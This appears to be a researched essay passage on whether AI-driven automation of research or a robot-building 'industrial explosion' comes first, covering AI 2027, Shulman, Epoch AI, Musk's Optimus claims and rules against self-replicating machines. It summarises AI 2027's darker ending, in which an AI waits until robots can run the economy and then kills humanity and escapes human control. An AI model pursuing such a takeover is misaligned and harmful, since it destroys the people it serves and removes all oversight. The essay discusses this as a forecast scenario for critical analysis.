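TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the reasoning from a precedent, American bomber production in the Second World War, which went from zero to one an hour in three years. OpenBrain would be valuable enough, on this reasoning, to buy Ford for $40 billion and convert its plants to making robots. The bomber figure matches Ford's Willow Run plant near Detroit, where construction started in 1941 and production reached one bomber an hour in 1944.

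Willow Run is good evidence that a rich country can redirect an existing industry fast when cost is not a constraint. It is weaker evidence for repeated doubling, because Ford could hire tens of thousands of workers and get engines from other companies, and the bombers didn't help to build the next factory. The scenario also needs the conversion to go about three times as fast as it did in wartime. Superintelligent planning might achieve that by avoiding the false starts that delayed Willow Run, but machine tools would still take time to make and install.

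In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI waits until it has enough robots to run the economy, then kills humanity with a biological weapon and sends self-replicating probes into space. The robots have to come first because without them the AI would still need human miners and electricians.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI since the 2000s, described much the same sequence in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He expects AI research to be automated first because the returns look high. In computer chips, each doubling of research effort produced several doublings of performance, and AI could get similar returns from its own labour.

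Like Davidson and Hadshar, Shulman starts the physical stage with AI directing human workers, and he expects the car industry to switch to making robots. That choice is sensible because carmakers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year at about a tonne and a half each, which is the weight of more than a billion person-sized robots. But weight overstates how many robots the industry could make, since a robot needs dozens of precise joints that a car doesn't need.

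After publishing AI 2027, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, and then earlier again. In November 2026 he wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away rather than a few months. A revised date for the intelligence explosion is also little evidence about when the robots would arrive, because nothing comparable has happened in robotics.

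The scenario is based on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but its authors still call their work "an impossible task". Exercises and comments can reveal overlooked steps and show that a sequence is coherent, but not that it is likely. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, however natural it seems to the reader.

### Broad automation first

Several researchers associated with Epoch AI reject the idea that AI research will advance far ahead of everything else. In a 2025 essay for Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic effect will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They noted that research and development explains only a small part of past productivity growth, and they doubted that it would be easy to automate. Researchers run equipment, manage long projects and deal with other people, so an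 AI that could do all of a researcher's job could probably already do most other jobs.

On this view, acceleration comes from the whole economy. AI takes over tasks in offices, warehouses and factories, the extra output pays for more chips and robots, and those automate further tasks. Self-replicating industry would therefore develop alongside superhuman AI and help to produce it. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu have compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but this was one of many changes that depended on one another.

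Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, says the economy-wide loop should take decades if shortages of computing power slow AI research and if factory construction and regulation slow automation. The AI 2027 team rejects the first bottleneck, arguing that smarter researchers would use chips more efficiently and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms.

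The evidence for that reply comes from years when the supply of chips was also growing fast. If experiments need ever more computing power, only Erdil and Barnett's loop remains.

Their argument about the breadth of a researcher's job is weaker for AI than for other sciences. A chemist has to handle samples, but nearly all of an AI researcher's work happens on a computer, where experiment results are also easy to score. AI companies know this work better than any other and can automate it without needing a customer or a regulator's permission. The small contribution of research to past growth isn't decisive either, because only a tiny share of people were researchers, and AI could change that share.

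Events in 2026 favour the view that AI research speeds up first, at least at the start. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. No robot workforce had grown nearly as fast. But Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. A doubling is also compatible with both views, since the dispute is over whether the speed-up continues once the easy gains run out.

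Both sides have a stake in the debate. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads an organisation whose reputation depends on AI 2027.

In one branch of *A 2032 takeoff story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, an industrial explosion comes after AI surpasses every human programmer but before superintelligence. Superintelligence is still about 18 months away, and the next advance depends on AI that learns continually from experience, for which data are scarce. China takes the lead by making more chips, largely because it has more robots. It wins a war of drones and robots by "industrially exploding harder than the US", and then reaches superintelligence first.

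In this scenario, the industrial explosion comes after AI has automated programming but before it far surpasses people at everything. The details are as speculative as those of AI 2027, but the general point is useful. "AI first" could mean the first superhuman programmer or the first superintelligence, and a robot boom could fall between them. The longer that interval is, the less sense it makes to ask whether the intelligence explosion or the industrial explosion came first.

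### Musk's predictions about Optimus

In 2026 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla's robot Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine (a self-replicating machine) and that there would be a billion humanoid robots within ten years. If he is right, Tesla would be selling self-replicating machines before a superintelligence designed one.

Companies have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Reaching a billion in ten years would take more than 13 doublings, or one about every nine months. That is faster than solar panels, smartphones or electric cars spread, and the pace would have to continue until there was about one humanoid for every eight people. Tesla would need a thousand years to make a billion robots at its long-term target of a million a year.

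Musk has a financial interest in the robots he describes, and the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025 includes a goal of delivering a million of them. His record of predicting dates is poor. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the next year. The company began a small paid service in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Early in 2025 he aimed to build several thousand Optimus robots that year, but a year later he conceded that the robot was doing little work in Tesla's factories.

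Tesla has sometimes delivered late what sceptics said it would never deliver, so its record gives more reason to doubt the ten-year timeline than to doubt that Tesla will build the robots. The claim about a von Neumann machine is weaker, because robots that only assemble other robots would not give Tesla closure. Musk's forecasts are best treated as evidence of where Tesla intends to spend money.

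### Deciding against full self-replication

Nearly all of these scenarios assume that someone will build a self-sufficient replicator as soon as it is possible, but people could decide not to. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, drew up guidelines for nanotechnology after a 1999 workshop. In them, the institute said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It also discouraged designs that could evolve and called for ways to limit the spread of replicating systems and trace their origins.

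One way to meet such rules is to make every machine depend on something it cannot make. Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which replicators do not carry complete instructions and act only on signals from a central computer. Copying stops if the signal stops. Barring machines from making one of their essential parts, such as a control chip, would have a similar effect. The institute had molecular machines in mind, but both methods would also work for robots and factories.

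Biologists have accepted limits of this kind before. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, they used weakened bacteria for some genetic experiments so that an escaped strain would not survive outside the laboratory. This shows that researchers will accept a handicap in a replicator when it inconveniences them little. In December 2024, 38 scientists called on colleagues not to create "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones and which might evade immune systems. Nobody can yet know whether other researchers will comply.

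People on Earth could forgo full self-replication without losing much growth. A factory system that made 99% of its own mass and bought its control chips could grow almost as fast as a complete replicator if the chip supplier kept up. An industrial explosion might then happen without any self-replicating machine in the strict sense, and whoever controlled the chips could slow it down. Making every part locally would be far more valuable on another planet, where a delivery might take months or years.

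Competition is the main threat to such rules. A government at war would have reason to remove a dependence that an enemy could exploit, and it could probably do so in secret by adding a chip plant to an otherwise complete system. If replicating industry comes gradually, governments can write and test limits while people still run the factories. But in AI 2027's darker ending, the superintelligence comes first and designs the factories itself, so rules would bind it only if people had built them in beforehand.
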